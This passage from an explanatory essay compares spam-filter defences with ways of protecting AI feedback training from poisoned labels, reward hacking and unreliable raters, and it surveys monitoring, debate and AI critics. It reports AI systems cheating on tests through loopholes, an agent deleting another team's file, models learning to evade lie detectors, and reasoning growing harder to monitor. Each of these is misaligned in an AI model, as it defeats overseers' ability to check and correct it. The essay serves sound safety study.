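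RONI, the defence that discards any message that makes a small test filter worse, needed mail with trustworthy labels to test the filter on. To apply it to human ratings, a developer would need comparisons whose correct answers were beyond doubt.

It would also need a great deal of computing power. RONI trains ten small filters to test one message. Bukharin and colleagues needed about 32 GPU-hours to train one reward model with 8 billion parameters, so training ten to test a single comparison would take about 320 GPU-hours. Training on far fewer comparisons would take less computing power, but the reward model might then learn too little for the test to be informative. Testing a whole batch from one supplier is more realistic. This could catch a dataset that makes the reward model generally worse, but probably not a backdoor, which has no effect until a prompt contains the trigger.

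It would take less work to discard every comparison in which the trained reward model disagrees with the rater. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of what this would lose. It examined 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset about helpful and harmless answers, along with an open reward model trained partly on them. In 26% of the comparisons, or about 42,000, the model still preferred the answer that the rater had rejected after this training. In 8% of all comparisons, it had agreed with the rater before the training and disagreed afterwards.

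To check whether the raters were at fault, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, which was trained separately from the reward model, judge the answers too. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater on 86% of the comparisons where the reward model had agreed both before and after training, but on only 34% of those where the reward model had disagreed both times, so the two models often disagreed with the same labels.

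Some of those labels are probably careless, and the researchers attribute part of the disagreement to ambiguous comparisons. But two models can share a bias that the raters noticed. When Revel and colleagues rewrote answers in a more positive tone, the reward model often disagreed more with the raters, so the disagreement is partly about style. A developer who deleted every disputed comparison would lose some of the evidence needed to correct the reward model. Newsletters that only a minority of users called spam posed a similar problem for email filters.

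Disputed comparisons are still a sensible place to look for errors. Having a second person read 42,000 comparisons is a large job, but much smaller than rereading all 160,800.

### Choosing and weighing raters

Developers have more control over raters than mail providers had over users. They can hire and train them, decide who judges which answers, and pay more for accurate work. If they assign comparisons at random, a dishonest contractor can't choose which subject to corrupt.

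Random selection could also protect a chatbot's feedback buttons, as Hotmail's panel limited false votes. In the attack that planted a false fact about an invented animal, the attacker needed about 465 prompts to collect 200 approving votes. If the service accepted ratings for only 1% of answers, chosen at random, the attacker would need about 46,500 prompts. But the service would lose 99% of its honest votes, which matters less to a company with hundreds of millions of users than to a small one.

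Developers can also mix in check questions, which are comparisons whose correct answer they already know. These catch people who click at random or misunderstand the instructions. Passing them is weak evidence that someone can judge questions the developer can't answer.

A statistical method needs no known answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) devised it for doctors who disagree about the same patient. For comparisons of two answers, a simple version works like this:

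1. Treat the majority's choice in each comparison as correct.
2. Measure how often each rater agrees with these choices.
3. Decide each comparison again, giving more weight to the raters who agreed more often.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

A rater whose estimated accuracy is *a* gets a weight of ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)]. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one 90% rater can outvote five 60% raters.

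The method assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Suppose ten raters judge 100 comparisons, and in 30 of them the wrong answer is very persuasive. Nine raters choose the persuasive answer in all 30 and are right about the other 70. The tenth checks the sources and is always right. The method starts by treating the majority's answers as correct, so it estimates that the nine are 100% accurate and the tenth is 70% accurate, and repeating the steps doesn't change these estimates. The true figures are the reverse, so the method gives the least weight to the only rater who recognised the persuasive answers as wrong.

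Vipul's Razor awarded trust to reporters who agreed with other trusted reporters, so it could reinforce mistakes they shared. This weakness mattered less for spam, because most spam didn't fool most people. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters approved 65% of the model's wrong answers after RLHF. Adding more raters of the same kind would tend to confirm those mistakes. Check questions would help only if they included persuasive errors, which someone would first have to detect.

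### Evidence beyond the answer

Even when a forged bank notice fooled its readers, email providers could check where it came from. AI developers also have evidence that doesn't depend on an answer's wording.

Overseers can check a program by running tests that the policy never saw in training. Such tests exposed the cheating in the experiment with three loopholes. Nobody can run such a test on a legal analysis or a research plan.

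Agents also leave records of what they did. The agent in Gray Swan's tests that deleted another team's file could have reported only that the task was complete, but a log of its commands would still show the deletion. Such a log is probably the closest match to a server's record of who connected to it. The log is reliable as long as the agent can't control the logging software.

A model's written reasoning can be even more revealing, since it sometimes includes a statement that a trick will pass the tests without solving the problem. But this evidence may be getting weaker. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful techniques for monitoring what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, could degrade as AI develops.

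*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives two examples of this. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic has therefore put more work into tools that inspect a model's internal activity. The company already uses monitors based on these tools in its products, but as of December 2026, the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

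A further problem is that using any of this evidence in training can teach a model to fake it. Spammers had to give up some of a botnet's usefulness to fake network signals, but a model can change its written reasoning without giving anything up, and tends to do so if training rewards the change. For instance, training a model against a lie detector can make it either more honest or better at evading the detector. Honesty is more likely when the detector catches most lies and the KL penalty is strong.

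It is safer to keep some monitors out of training and use them only to check the finished model, as Google kept a separate collection of messages for testing new filters. This separation is hard to maintain, because a developer who retrains a model each time a monitor flags it, and stops when the monitor no longer does, is still selecting for models that the monitor misses. Using several independent checks would reduce this risk, because a fault would have to escape all of them.

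### Making attacks expensive

Spam became manageable partly because sending it cost money. A policy in training bears no such cost, because the developer pays for every answer the policy tries. If the developer buys more computing power, the policy's search for the reward model's errors becomes more thorough.

The KL penalty somewhat resembles a price, because the policy loses some reward as it moves away from the starting model. But it applies to good and bad changes alike, whereas a blacklist mainly burdens spammers. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early.

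Reducing the score advantage of an exploit is more promising. In the earlier example, an invented statistic raised an answer's score by 3 points, and with β at 0.5 the share of such answers could grow from 0.1% to 29%. If an auditor cut the advantage to 1 point, the share would reach only about 0.7%. As with spam, the defence doesn't have to catch everything. But a spammer who earns too little may give up, whereas training continues to reinforce whatever else scores well.

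Like spammers, outsiders who cast false votes on chatbots have costs, so logins, rate limits and higher account prices should work against them much as they did in email.

### Can AI help people judge?

Nearly all the defences described so far work best when somebody can recognise spam or a bad answer. Email users could usually recognise spam, because they knew what they wanted to read and an advertisement had to reveal what it was selling. Scalable oversight research tries to help raters recognise bad answers when an AI's work is difficult to judge.

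Debate is one of the main methods for overseeing AI. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for different answers to a question about a story. The judges hadn't read the story, but software confirmed which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without help.

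Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. Wen and colleagues found the opposite when a single model argued for its own answer. A false claim is easier to spot when an opponent has a reason to attack it.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

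The judges in both experiments could have understood the text but couldn't see it. A rater who compares two legal analyses may have all the documents and still be unable to follow them. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried debate on more kinds of task, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat the single-expert arrangement on all of them. But it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. On other tasks, including mathematics, the results of that comparison were mixed.

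AI can also point out errors instead of arguing for an answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise computer programs. They had people insert bugs into code and describe them, so the researchers knew what a good criticism should mention. On programs with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's criticism to a human's in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

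These results are encouraging, though they come from models much weaker than today's. A stronger critic may find more errors, but a stronger policy may make errors that are harder to explain to a person. Code is also a favourable case, because a reviewer can often run it to check whether the critic is right.

### Judging research proposals

AI safety research, which developers increasingly want to automate, is some of the hardest work to check. Often nobody can tell whether a research plan is good until someone has carried it out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether current models can judge such plans as well as experienced researchers do.

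Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four safety researchers scored three proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The two pairs had not talked to each other, so the experimenters could compare one pair's judgments with the other's.

Before discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. It rose to 68% for revised scores that a researcher was strongly confident in. Some disagreements had been about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal, which is easy to fix in conversation. The final test uses only the 92 comparisons where the two scores differ by at least two points, and estimated agreement on these was 77%.

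The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference in about 55 of 92 cases (60%), where guessing would give 46. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both do very well on general tests of agents.

With only 92 comparisons, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models. The gap between the best model and the researchers is harder to dismiss, especially because the comparisons were relatively clear cases, where at least one researcher saw a big difference in quality.

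The test's design may explain part of the gap. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 comparisons between proposals for different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor the model a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model did little reasoning and could not search the web.

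A more basic difficulty is that the researchers' preferences are opinions. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a leading conference. Its labels come from the reviewers' soundness scores, which are also opinions. In either test, a model could lose marks for noticing a flaw the experts had missed.
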